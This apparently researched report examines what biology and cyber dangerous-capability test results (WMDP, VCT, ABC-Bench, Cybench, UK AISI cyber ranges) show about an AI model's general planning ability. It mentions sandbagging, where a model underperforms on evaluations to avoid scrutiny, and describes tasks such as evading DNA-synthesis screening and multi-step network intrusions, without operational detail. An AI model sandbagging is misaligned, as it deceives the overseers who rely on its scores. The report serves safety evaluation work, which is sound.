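# What biology and cyber test results say about an AI system's general ability to plan and act

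## The inference and the terms it uses

AI developers test new models for dangerous skills before release, mostly one domain at a time. One team checks whether the model could help someone work with pathogens, and another checks whether it can break into computers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, lists these domains alongside chemical, radiological and nuclear knowledge, manipulation, deception, AI research and autonomous operation.

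Suppose a new model answers troubleshooting questions about virus experiments as well as a specialist does, or solves hacking exercises that professionals find hard. Someone who reads the result may want to know whether the model could also do something the test didn't measure, such as moving a small company's accounts to a new system over three weeks, alone, while coping with missing records, suppliers who don't reply and its own mistakes. Inferring that it could from a high score, or that it couldn't from a low one, requires assumptions about what the test measured and how well skill at one task predicts skill at another.

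### Capability, elicitation and uplift

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model has a skill that could enable severe harm, such as helping with pathogens or hacking. According to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the think tank CSIS, a capability becomes dangerous when it materially weakens a constraint on some credible path to harm. A skill doesn't qualify just because it is difficult. A score on tests from one domain is a narrow result, however hard the tests are.

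General agentic capability is the ability to plan and carry out long, multi-step tasks with tools across many domains, recovering from errors without human help. Casper and Mindermann's definition of an AI agent covers most of this: a system that makes plans to achieve goals, adapts over many steps with uncertain outcomes, and acts on its surroundings (for example, by creating files or delegating to other agents) with little or no human oversight. The word "general" requires that ability to extend across many domains. A system that could only run a network intrusion from start to finish would be an agent, and a worrying one, but it would lack general agentic capability.

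Testers cannot observe a capability directly. They see only what a model does under conditions they have chosen. Elicitation is their attempt to get the model's best performance through prompting, tools, computing budget and fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose). Much of this work goes into the scaffold, the software around a model that lets it run code or use a calculator. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), a comparison of scaffolds on a benchmark for AI assistants, warns that published scores mix what the model can do with what the scaffold lets it do. The European Union's code of practice is meant to limit this problem. It requires signatories to use state-of-the-art elicitation that matches both the capabilities of potential misusers and the model's expected use, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*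 (2025).

A high score is stronger evidence of ability than a low score is of inability. A model that solves a problem without cheating can solve that problem, but a model that fails may have done so because the testers gave it poor tools. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI capability, repeats an observation by the safety laboratory Apollo Research that models which fail without tools or scaffolding often succeed with better elicitation.

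Capability also differs from propensity, a model's tendency to behave in a certain way. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) defines the difference mathematically. More of a capability always raises the chance of success, while too much or too little of a propensity can lower it. The paper's example is a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option is worth most on average ($15, against $10 and $5). A very cautious model would take the certain $10 and a reckless one would take the 1% chance, so both would choose badly even if they could calculate the averages correctly.

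The distinction between capability and propensity matters here because a high hacking score is no evidence that a model would hack anyone unprompted, and a low score may reflect a propensity to underperform rather than a lack of skill. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls it sandbagging when a model performs below its capabilities on evaluations, potentially to avoid scrutiny or restrictions. According to a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the EU code has providers examine propensities as a source of risk in addition to capabilities.

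Uplift is the difference a model makes to a human user. An uplift study, as Bengio and colleagues define it, compares how people perform on a task with an AI system and with a baseline such as ordinary internet access. CSIS describes uplift as adding rungs to a ladder on which each person or organisation already has some, such as money, training or materials. Uplift is hard to use as evidence of what a model could do alone, because the human does an unknown share of the planning. A novice who finishes a laboratory protocol with a model's help may have persisted and noticed mistakes unaided, while the model supplied facts. Conversely, a model that plans very well might give a well-equipped state laboratory no uplift, because the laboratory can already do that planning itself.

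### The time horizon

The time horizon measures how well a model does agentic work. It is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced models, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025).

To estimate it, METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks against the clock and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. (Where no usable human time exists, it relies on estimates.) A model with a scaffold then attempts every task several times, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail. Finally METR fits a curve to the results:

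$$p_{\text{success}} = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

Here *t* is the time a human takes to do the task, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and the formula gives one half.

Take an invented model with *h* = 120 minutes and *β* = 1. It has an even chance on a two-hour task. On a 30-minute task, log 120 − log 30 is log 4, or about 1.39, and the chance of success comes to 80%. On an eight-hour task the sign flips and the chance drops to 20%. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) also gives the formula turned round, for the horizon at any success rate *p*:

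$$h_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

For *p* = 0.8 this gives 120 × ¼ = 30 minutes, as it should. A second model with the same two-hour horizon but *β* = 2 would have an 80% horizon of 60 minutes, so two models with the same headline figure can differ considerably in how reliable they are on short tasks. One of the original paper's main authors notes in a list of common misreadings for METR (2026) that some tasks need a success rate of 98% or more before they are worth automating.

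METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon measures how difficult a task is, and that agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Probably the most common misreading is that a model with this horizon can work by itself for two hours. Because the measure uses human time to represent difficulty, it also assumes that work that takes people a long time is, on the whole, hard for models. Its curve resembles those of item response theory, the branch of psychometrics that models a test-taker's ability against the difficulty of each question, but item response theory learns that difficulty from the test-takers' answers.

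A time horizon measures the length of the tasks a system can complete and, to some extent, its ability to recover from errors. It doesn't measure much breadth, because the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It is therefore a better measure of general agentic capability than a virology quiz, but still an incomplete one.

### Three inferences

Someone who concludes from an expert-level hacking score that a model could handle the company accounts is inferring high general capability from a high narrow result. Kwa and colleagues make a guarded version of this inference in a footnote. They write that their forecasts concern software tasks only, but that "given past correlations in different areas of AI performance" a model with a one-month horizon may be significantly generally capable. Supporting this conclusion requires a record of how models that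 excel in one domain perform in others. The inference fails for specialized systems, such as a chess program that can beat a grandmaster but cannot reconcile an invoice. Similarly, if a developer had trained a model on hacking exercises and little else, its score would be a poor guide to its bookkeeping ability.

A developer whose model does badly on virology questions may conclude that it couldn't manage any long and dangerous project. This inference goes from a low score on a narrow test to low general capability, and it is used to rule out danger. It resembles what *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) calls an "inability argument", in which a developer shows that a model lacks dangerous capabilities even before anyone adds safeguards. Showing this is already difficult within one domain, and Casper and Mindermann judge that current tests cannot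 yet rule out a given harmful capability.

To apply the argument to other domains, the developer also has to know that the elicitation was good enough to find the skill, and that the low score came from the model's general weakness rather than a gap in its knowledge. For example, removing virology papers from the training data could give a model a very low score on a virology test without making it any worse at planning.

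An observer may also infer high narrow capability from high general capability, for example by concluding that a model that completes week-long software projects must also be dangerous in biology. Useful evidence for this inference would come from giving strong agents tasks in a domain they know little about and measuring how far planning, searching and retrying make up for the missing knowledge. An excellent project manager lacks a virologist's knowledge, but might acquire some of it with a library and a month to study.

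A strong correlation between biology scores and general capability would bear on all three inferences without settling any of them. Here is an invented population of 100 models:

| | High general capability | Low general capability |
|---|---|---|
| High biology score | 20 | 15 |
| Low biology score | 5 | 60 |

Of the 35 models with high biology scores, 20 (57%) are generally capable. Of the 65 with low scores, 60 (92%) are not. Of the 25 generally capable models, 20 (80%) have high biology scores. The rules "low biology means low general capability" and "high general capability means high biology" are equivalent if they allow no exceptions, because any one of the five generally capable models with low biology scores (the bottom left cell) is a counterexample to both. If they allow exceptions, they can hold at different rates, here 92% and 80%.

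A low biology score correctly rules out general capability 92% of the time, but the five models it misses are a fifth of all the generally capable ones, which the exercise is meant to catch. The 92% would also fall as models improve. Suppose that 75 in every 100 models become generally capable and that biology scores stay as closely tied to capability as before, so that one in five capable models still scores low, as do four in five of the others. A low score would then correctly rule out general capability only 57% of the time.

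### Four premises

The step from an expert score in biology or hacking to the accounts project packs several claims into one:

1. The score reflects a real skill.
2. That skill rests largely on an ability shared across domains.
3. The shared ability also drives agentic tasks.
4. Success on agentic benchmarks carries over to long real work.

A score can fail to reflect a skill in two ways, which *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes with terms from psychology. Construct underrepresentation means that the test leaves out part of the skill, as a written virology exam leaves out lab work. Construct irrelevance means that something other than the skill raises or lowers the score. For example, a model may score higher on a hacking exercise because it saw the solution during training, or lower because it failed to follow the required answer format.

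It is harder to tell from the score itself whether a skill rests on something shared with other skills. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) explains why with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far has been green, which fits the hypothesis that emeralds are green. It fits equally well the hypothesis that they are "grue", meaning green if first examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. The two hypotheses predict different colors only for emeralds first examined after that date. Solved hacking exercises raise the same problem, because the model may be good at spotting familiar flaws in small programs, at security, or at pursuing a goal through obstacles, and each description fits the results. More exercises of the same sort won't show which description is right, but tests where the descriptions predict different results might.

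The third premise is about the difference between knowing and doing. Kwa and colleagues sorted the failed runs of two models into categories that included poor planning, abandoning a task too early and repeating actions that had already failed. A model has almost no opportunity to fail in these ways on an exam made of separate questions, so a high mark is weak evidence that it would avoid such failures elsewhere.

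METR describes its tasks as self-contained and well-specified, with success criteria that a computer can check. Most real jobs involve other people and draw on earlier conversations and half-remembered context. A script can't verify that a company's accounts are in order and its suppliers are satisfied.

Good evidence for each premise could still leave the conclusion unsupported. Reynolds's main thesis is that warrant for separate inferences doesn't automatically compose:

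$$\mathrm{Warr}(C_1) \wedge \mathrm{Warr}(C_2) \not\Rightarrow \mathrm{Warr}(C_2 \circ C_1)$$

There may be enough evidence for inference *C*₁ and enough for inference *C*₂, but not enough for *C*₁ followed by *C*₂. This can happen when two studies use the same term for different things. For example, one team might find a common dimension behind exam-style benchmarks, another might find one behind agentic benchmarks, and both might call what they found general ability. The second and third premises would each seem to have support, but if the two dimensions differ, the exam scores are still not evidence about performance on the agentic tasks.

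Doubts about the premises also compound. A reader who gives each of the four premises an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all four together about 41%. This is the chance that the hacking score is a good reason to think the model can do the accounts. The chance that the model can do them could be higher, because it might have picked up the ability another way, such as through separate training on long tasks.

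Using a low score to rule out danger requires changing the premises. The score would have to reflect a real lack of skill, and the test would have to depend so heavily on the shared ability that a generally strong model would be very unlikely to do badly on it. The second condition is hard to meet, because a strong model may do badly simply because it doesn't know the subject.

Reynolds allows for bypassing the whole chain by studying the target directly. If someone has already watched the model run several projects like the accounts project, its virology score hardly matters. Direct measurement is limited for work that takes weeks, though. Since May 2026, METR has marked time horizons above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks.

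## What biology tests measure

Biology tests differ in how much they require a model to do, and a model's ability to plan can affect its score only if the task requires planning. A model may only have to pick one of four answers, or it may have to work for hours with a command line and bioinformatics software, or advise a novice at a laboratory bench.

### Multiple-choice knowledge

In *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), Li, Pan and colleagues introduced the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a public set of four-option questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. The first version had 4,157 questions and cost more than $200,000 to develop. Publishing dangerous questions would help attackers, so the set instead covers what a person would learn on the way to hazardous knowledge, alongside it, or as a component of it.

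Guessing on this four-choice test earns 25%. Human experts score 60%, and OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, scored about 87%, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*. That leaves little room for newer models to stand out. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives more recent scores on the chemistry questions, ranging from 58.6% to 78.2% for Beam, the company's first open-weight model (one that anyone can download), and other open models. Reflection AI compared the probabilities each model gave to the four answer letters and didn't let it write out any reasoning, so these scores may understate what the models know.

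The biology questions follow the stages of a biological attack, but a model can answer each one without using its other answers to decide what to do next. Li and colleagues take a low score as a sign that a model probably lacks the knowledge to help with misuse, but they caution that a high-scoring model "may still lack the reasoning ability to combine the knowledge" into the sequence of steps needed to make a weapon.

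A high WMDP score could still be indirect evidence of broader ability, if models that do well on it also do well on everything else. Ren, Basart and colleagues tested this in *Safetywashing* (2024), a study of whether safety benchmarks measure anything besides capability. They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary benchmarks and put every benchmark on the same scale, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Then they used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of scores on which the models differed most:

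$$c_i = \sum_{j} w_j z_{ij}$$

Here *z*ᵢⱼ is model *i*'s rescaled score on benchmark *j*, *w*ⱼ is that benchmark's weight, and *c*ᵢ is the model's capability score. This single score accounted for about 71% of the variation between models. The final step was to compare the models' capability rankings with their rankings on each safety benchmark.

The more capable models knew more hazardous biology, and the relationship was close. Scores on WMDP's biology questions had a rank correlation of −0.875 with general capability and a correlation of −0.911 with the amount of computing used in training. The correlations are negative because Ren and colleagues score every safety benchmark so that a higher number means a safer model, which means a model that answers more WMDP questions correctly gets a lower score.

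The models in this comparison date from 2024 or earlier, and the largest was more than a hundred times the size of the smallest. Two knowledge tests on almost any subjects would rank models this varied in a similar order. The capability score came entirely from benchmarks in which a model answers questions or completes text, on subjects such as common sense, mathematics and medicine. The correlation is therefore good evidence that knowledge of biology grew along with other knowledge and reasoning in those models. It is no evidence about planning or using tools, because none of the 12 benchmarks required either. The correlation would also not hold for a model whose developer had deliberately removed its knowledge of biology.

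### Troubleshooting questions

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is closer to laboratory work. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio designed it to measure the practical knowledge virologists use when experiments go wrong, including knowledge usually learned in the lab and the ability to interpret images. The version SecureBio used in April 2026 had 322 questions. It leaves out general molecular biology and overtly hazardous material.

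Each VCT question requires a model to select all the true statements from a list and none of the false ones. A list of four statements allows 15 possible selections and a list of ten allows 1,023, so guessing rarely succeeds. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, Epoch AI reports that expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties. Epoch AI rates the VCT as more informative than multiple-choice sets such as WMDP.

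OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 52.0%, higher than any expert who had taken the test. Its successor scored about 54%, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. Open models have also outscored the experts. On the 107 text-only questions of a version from July 2026, Reflection AI's best result was 56.4%, for GLM-5.2, compared with 21.1% for experts. But differences of a few points between such reports mean little. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), which compared developers' documents, found that developers sometimes reported the same benchmark in different ways, and gave the VCT as an example.

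All-or-nothing scoring makes the gap between models and experts look wider than it is. If a question has seven statements and a model judges each one correctly 91% of the time, independently of the others, it will get the whole question right about 52% of the time (0.91⁷). By the same arithmetic, the experts' 22% score corresponds to judging about 81% of the statements correctly.

The VCT tests diagnosis, which is one part of recovering from errors. A scientist has already noticed that something went wrong, described it and listed the possible explanations. The model doesn't have to decide which experiment to run next, wait for the result or change its plan.

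World-Class Biology, another SecureBio test, gives the model less help because it must write its own answers, which is harder than judging a list of statements. Its 96 questions cover research problems so specialised that only a handful of people know the field. PhD biologists average less than 14%, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68%. But the work still ends when the model submits its answer.

Models have now improved so much that they answer many of these questions correctly, so those questions reveal little about how current models differ. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) at the research institute RAND applied item response theory to biology benchmarks and found that many tasks had become uninformative and that recent gains were concentrated in the difficult ones.

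### Computer-based agent tasks

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) requires a model to act. The model gets a goal, a command line, a programming environment and, for some tasks, web search and specialist software. The three tasks, each with up to ten variants, are dividing a DNA sequence into pieces that a laboratory could order and join, disguising a sequence from the screening software that DNA suppliers use, and writing a program that makes a laboratory robot join pieces of DNA.

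For the human baseline, Liu and colleagues recruited biologists with a PhD or equivalent experience and at least two years of programming in Python. They had up to five hours per task and together spent 175 hours. The study tested eight models ten times each. These are the mean scores, with partial credit and without the attempts that models refused:

| Task | Experts | Lowest model | Highest model |
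|---|---|---|---|
| Dividing a sequence | 33% | 70% | 100% |
| Evading screening | 22% | 39% | 78% |
| Programming the robot | 20% | 51% | 100% |

Scores on *ABC-Bench* have risen quickly. The best model averaged 53% across the tasks in an earlier version from 2025, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro averages about 91% in the 2026 results. Models do worst at evading screening, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the lack of a published protocol to follow. This is relevant to planning ability because following a known method requires less planning than inventing one.

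The experts' low scores probably exaggerate the models' lead. Biologists would normally do some of this work with dedicated design software, but the study required them to write code, and several made programming errors. Liu and colleagues consider the emphasis on code the benchmark's main limitation. A high score shows that a model can write, run and revise a program, which is a skill it could use outside biology. But the score doesn't separate that skill from the model's knowledge of DNA.

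Liu and colleagues also tried the robot task in a real laboratory, using OpenAI's o4-mini-high. A person photographed the robot's layout, told the model where the materials were, ran its programs and sent back any error messages. The model typically fixed these errors in one round, and all three experiments produced the correct DNA. It did better here than in simulation. The researchers suspect this is because the model had to check its own work in simulation and didn't always do so, while in the laboratory the person kept running the program until no errors were left. If they are right, the person made up for a weakness in the model's agency rather than in its knowledge of biology.

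Scoring rules can hide the same sort of weakness. When Reflection AI ran the sequence-dividing task with a stricter pass mark, Beam passed 23 of 28 completed attempts, or 82%. The company excluded two attempts in which Beam ran out of time after repeatedly calling a tool with incorrect arguments. Counting them would lower the score to 77%. Repeating failed actions is one of the problems that Kwa and colleagues recorded in long tasks. Beam was also inconsistent at evading screening. It averaged 27.9%, but 51.6% when only the best of its three attempts at each sequence was counted. The higher score depends on someone picking out the best attempt, which an agent working alone on a long project can't count on.

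Refusals are a bigger problem when interpreting low scores. GPT-5.4 and two of Anthropic's models refused every attempt at evading screening, so their results don't show whether they could do it. The version of GPT-5.6 Sol intended for release also refused the task outright, but a version without trained refusals set SecureBio's record, so a score of zero would have greatly understated the model's ability.

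SecureBio's newer agent tests require more sustained work. In ReproBAIT, an agent reads a scientific paper about a biological AI tool and rebuilds the tool. GPT-5.6 Sol recovered 82% of the original tools' published performance on average, which is impressive evidence of agentic ability, although much of the work is machine learning. Some biology tasks are still hard for current models. At its highest reasoning level, GPT-5.6 Sol passed only 28.7% of the data-analysis problems described in OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro*. SecureBio's scientists, who also questioned the model at length, concluded that it still needed human input because its judgement and perspective were limited.

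### People in a laboratory

The largest trial of AI help in a physical laboratory tested people as well as models. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. The 77 people in one group could use the internet and the leading language models of the time, while the 76 in the other could use only the internet. Participants worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The staff who assessed their samples didn't know which group the samples came from.

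Together, the five tasks resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a virus that carries genes into cells. The main outcome, registered in advance, was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the language model group (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). This difference could easily have arisen by chance (P = 0.759), and no individual task showed a statistically significant difference among all participants.

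The results showed signs of a smaller benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the people with language models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others (P = 0.059), and they did so about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps. For 21 of these, the share of people who reached the step was higher in the language-model group. A statistical model fitted afterwards to the pooled results estimated that access to language models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that access lowered the chance of success, to 2.62.

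So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without language models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they saw, they had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, so the null result is better evidence against a large effect than against a moderate one.

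The models had beaten experts on written tests, but they helped novices less than those results might imply. Hong and colleagues suggest this may be because novices don't recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. In the DNA-assembly task, models frequently gave them incorrect sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because sterile technique is easier to learn by watching someone do it. People who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells.

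The trial required long-term planning. Participants received goals but no protocols, chose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones, and could retry as often as they liked. In this respect, the trial was more like moving a company's accounts than any of the computer tests were. But the participants did the planning, and the models only answered their questions, an average of 23 a day, so the trial could not show whether a model could have managed the whole project.

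The models are also old now. Participants started with models such as o3 and Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 became available only about two weeks before the trial ended. Hong and colleagues caution that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case, or of what happens when someone connects models to additional tools. The trial is strong evidence about how much mid-2025 chatbots helped novices, but it is weak evidence about what a model from late 2026 could do alone.

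A smaller exercise shows how much scores depend on the user. Reflection AI gave 20 people without a science education five hours to write a laboratory plan for reconstructing a pandemic virus. Half used Beam and half used Kimi K3, a stronger open model. The Kimi group averaged 6.6 points and the Beam group 0.4, but eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero and one scored 56. These users all had the same model, so neither the zeros nor the 56 measure the model's own ability to plan.

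A study can have the model do more of the planning while people do the physical work. OpenAI and the biosecurity start-up Red Queen Bio had GPT-5 propose ways to improve a DNA-cloning protocol, analyse the results and revise its ideas over several rounds. This tests whether a model can learn from experiments, though in a simple system with one clear quantity to improve.

### Models that only design

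Some AI systems are extremely good at a biological task but can't plan at all. RFdiffusion3, which the University of Washington released in December 2025, designs proteins at the level of individual atoms. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) reports that it combines abilities that used to require several specialised models and is about ten times faster than its predecessor. A user gives such a model a specification and it returns designs. It doesn't choose the goal, look up missing information, or decide what to do when a design fails in the laboratory.

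Design models show that a system can be very good at biology and have no general agentic capability. But they are a limited counterexample because they can't take the VCT. A language model that does well on the test learned biology along with programming, history and many other subjects, so it is more likely to have other skills too. Extra training can still make a language model's skills somewhat uneven. For example, GPT-Rosalind-5.5, which OpenAI developed from GPT-5.5, is better than GPT-5.5 at biology and comparable to it elsewhere.

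SecureBio's ABLE benchmark tests whether language models can use protein-design and structure-prediction tools. One task requires writing a plan, and eight others each cover part of carrying it out. GPT-5.6 Sol did better than any other model on every task it attempted, but it refused the highest-level planning. A good result on the remaining tasks depends on both the agent's ability to choose and operate the tools and the quality of those tools. Because ABLE scores the steps separately, it doesn't show whether an early mistake would ruin the rest of the project.

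### What a high score shows about agency

If all these tests measured the same ability, they would rank models in roughly the same order. Reflection AI's results allow a rough check, because the company gave several of them to the same 13 open models. One was the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, a set of 100 troubleshooting questions about more dangerous organisms than those in the VCT. Here is how Beam did:

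| Test | Beam's score | Beam's rank | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 61% | 1st | 61% |
| VCT (text only) | 52% | tied for 3rd | 56.4% |
| World-Class Biology | 37.9% | 8th | 47.9% |
| ABC-Bench: dividing a sequence | 82.1% | 11th | 100% |
| ABC-Bench: evading screening | 27.9% | 11th | 46.2% |

Beam ranked near the bottom on the agent tasks, although the first two rows suggested it would be among the best. This is weak evidence because it comes from one model, the top five models on the pathogen test were within a percentage point of each other, and each agent task used only ten sequences. Beam's middling rank on World-Class Biology also shows that written tests can rank the same model differently. Still, even within biology, and among models that all know more than the experts, troubleshooting scores can be a poor guide to which model will act most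 effectively.

How much a high score shows about agency therefore depends on the type of test. A high WMDP score shows knowledge, and it is evidence of agency only because WMDP scores correlate with scores on other tests. A high VCT score suggests that a model can diagnose a problem in a virology project when someone describes it, but the model might still fail to notice the problem or abandon the project. Success on ABC-Bench is direct evidence that a model can pursue a goal with tools, at least when the goal is clear, most of the work is code and a human expert would have at most an afternoon to do it. Showing that the model could also do three weeks of bookkeeping would require evidence from outside biology.

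A trial like Hong and colleagues' measures uplift, so even a large benefit would not have shown how much of the planning the model did. To measure that, researchers would have to let the model direct the work and have people carry out its instructions without correcting them.

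## What cyber tests measure

In most biology tests, the work ends when the model submits an answer, or a person takes over. Hacking tests can let the model do everything, because the target is a computer and a model with the right tools can operate one. It runs a command, reads the output and chooses the next one. Many attempts fail, so the model won't get far unless it can recognise when an approach is failing and try another. This makes cyber tests a more direct measure of agency than most biology tests, although only within one domain.

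### Capture-the-flag tasks

The most common format is the capture-the-flag (CTF) task, a self-contained hacking exercise that a player solves by recovering a hidden string, the flag. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry et al., 2024) collects 40 of these tasks from four professional-level competitions, in areas including cryptography, web security and forensics. In one, the player faces a login page that asks for one-time passwords. To get in, the player must find a username and password in the supplied files, then find and exploit a bug in the code that checks the one-time passwords.

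Zhang and colleagues describe an agent's work on such a task as a loop with three parts:

$$r_t, a_t = \mathrm{Act}(m_t)$$

$$s_t, o_t = \mathrm{Execute}(s_{t-1}, a_t)$$

$$m_{t+1} = \mathrm{Update}(m_t, r_t, o_t)$$

At each step, the model reads its memory and writes a response that contains a command. Running the command changes the state of the computer and produces some output. The response and output then go into memory for the next step. To answer a multiple-choice question, the model only has to read and respond once. The 2024 agent kept only its instructions and its last three responses and outputs, so after a few steps it had no full record of what it had already tried.

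To give partial credit, Zhang and colleagues also split each task into a series of questions, such as which file contains the login details. These questions give the model much of the plan, so the score without them is the better measure of agency.

In competition, the first human team to solve each task took from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours, depending on the task. Without the guiding questions, the best models of 2024 solved no task that had taken the first team longer than 11 minutes. By November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 was solving about 82% of a Cybench subset at the first attempt (Peters, 2025, *Extending cyber task horizons*). David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, told the news site Axios that by the end of that year his company considered public cyber benchmarks "totally saturated" (*AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*).

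Persistence helps on CTF tasks. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of what security agents achieve for their cost, found that success on Cybench rises with the budget, because more money typically buys longer exploration and more chances to recover. On a defensive benchmark in the same study, runs that spent more did not necessarily do better. One likely reason for the Cybench result is that a wrong guess in a CTF does little harm and finding the flag confirms a correct one.

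Most CTF tasks still test one skill at a time, and a model can do well on them yet fail at longer tasks. In the security company Irregular's *Model Evaluation* of GPT-5.3-Codex, an OpenAI model from early 2026, the model scored 86% on short network security tasks and 72% on finding and exploiting software flaws, but completed none of the multi-stage scenarios, even with up to 1,000 tool calls per run. It often found a plausible way in, then lost track of what it was doing or failed to adapt when an earlier assumption proved wrong.

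The preceding model, GPT-5.2-Codex, had failed in a similar way. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* of that model says it failed because it didn't reliably order its steps and adapt over a long interaction, not because it lacked techniques, though other scaffolds might have brought out more capability. Someone who saw only the 86% would have overestimated what GPT-5.3-Codex could do in a long operation, even within hacking.

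The gap has since narrowed. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* reports that models can now chain single tasks into full operations, and mentions a group of agents that sustained an intrusion over several days.

### Cyber ranges

A cyber range is a simulated network on which an agent must complete a long chain of attack steps. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has built several. According to the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a realistic network layout forces an agent to backtrack and to use a weakness it found in one part of the network against another part.

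AISI's first two ranges were The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, and Cooling Tower, a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. In *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI compared seven models released from August 2024 to February 2026. It gave them different budgets of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o, the oldest model, completed an average of 1.7 steps of The Last Ones, while Claude Opus 4.6, the newest, completed 9.8.

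Performance also rose with the logarithm of the budget:

$$\text{steps} \approx a + b\,\log_{10}(\text{tokens})$$

Here *a* and *b* are constants for a given model, and *b* is the number of steps that a tenfold increase in the token budget adds. Opus 4.6 averaged about 16 steps with 100 million tokens, so its *b* is about 6. If the pattern continued, reaching an average of 22 steps would take a billion tokens. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59% and required no technical skill from the person running the model.

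AISI saw no levelling off in performance as the budget grew, which is some evidence that these models could sustain a long task. A model that forgot its plan after an hour would gain little from a larger budget. But performance grew only with the logarithm of the budget, so each further step took a larger increase than the last. The same pattern might appear if a mediocre planner were making up for its mistakes with many attempts.

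Counting steps can overstate progress. The best run in the study completed 22 of the 32 steps, or 69%, but AISI estimated that those steps would take a human expert about 6 of the 14 hours needed for the whole attack, or 43%. (AISI later put the whole attack at about 20 hours.) On the industrial range, the most recent models averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 of the 7 steps.

Two months after the newest of those models came out, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first to finish The Last Ones. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, an unusually large jump, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It did not complete Cooling Tower because it got stuck in that range's ordinary IT sections, so the result doesn't show how well it can handle industrial equipment.

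A newer version of Mythos Preview solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved The Last Ones in 3 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to distinguish a 30% success rate from a 60% one with much confidence. The two models had also been close on AISI's expert-level narrow tasks, which each test a specific skill. GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%, compared with 52.4% for GPT-5.4, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Results on short tasks predicted results on long ones much better for these models than for GPT-5.3-Codex.

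A range can also be easier than some short tasks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, an open model, finished the range The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. On ExploitBench, which requires turning known flaws in a browser component into working attacks, Kimi K3 did not achieve the most severe kind of attack in any of the 41 tasks, while the strongest models did so in 20 on average. Taking over a weakly defended network evidently doesn't require the most advanced technical skill, so a model can finish this range by being persistent and competent at many ordinary steps.

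The Last Ones has an attack route that its designers planted, so an agent has a reason to keep looking for a solution that real projects don't always offer. AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no planted route. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026), published on December 1, reports that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra did so 12 times out of 12, in about five hours. AISI had the models' cyber safeguards switched off, so the results measure the models' capabilities rather than what the public can get them to do.

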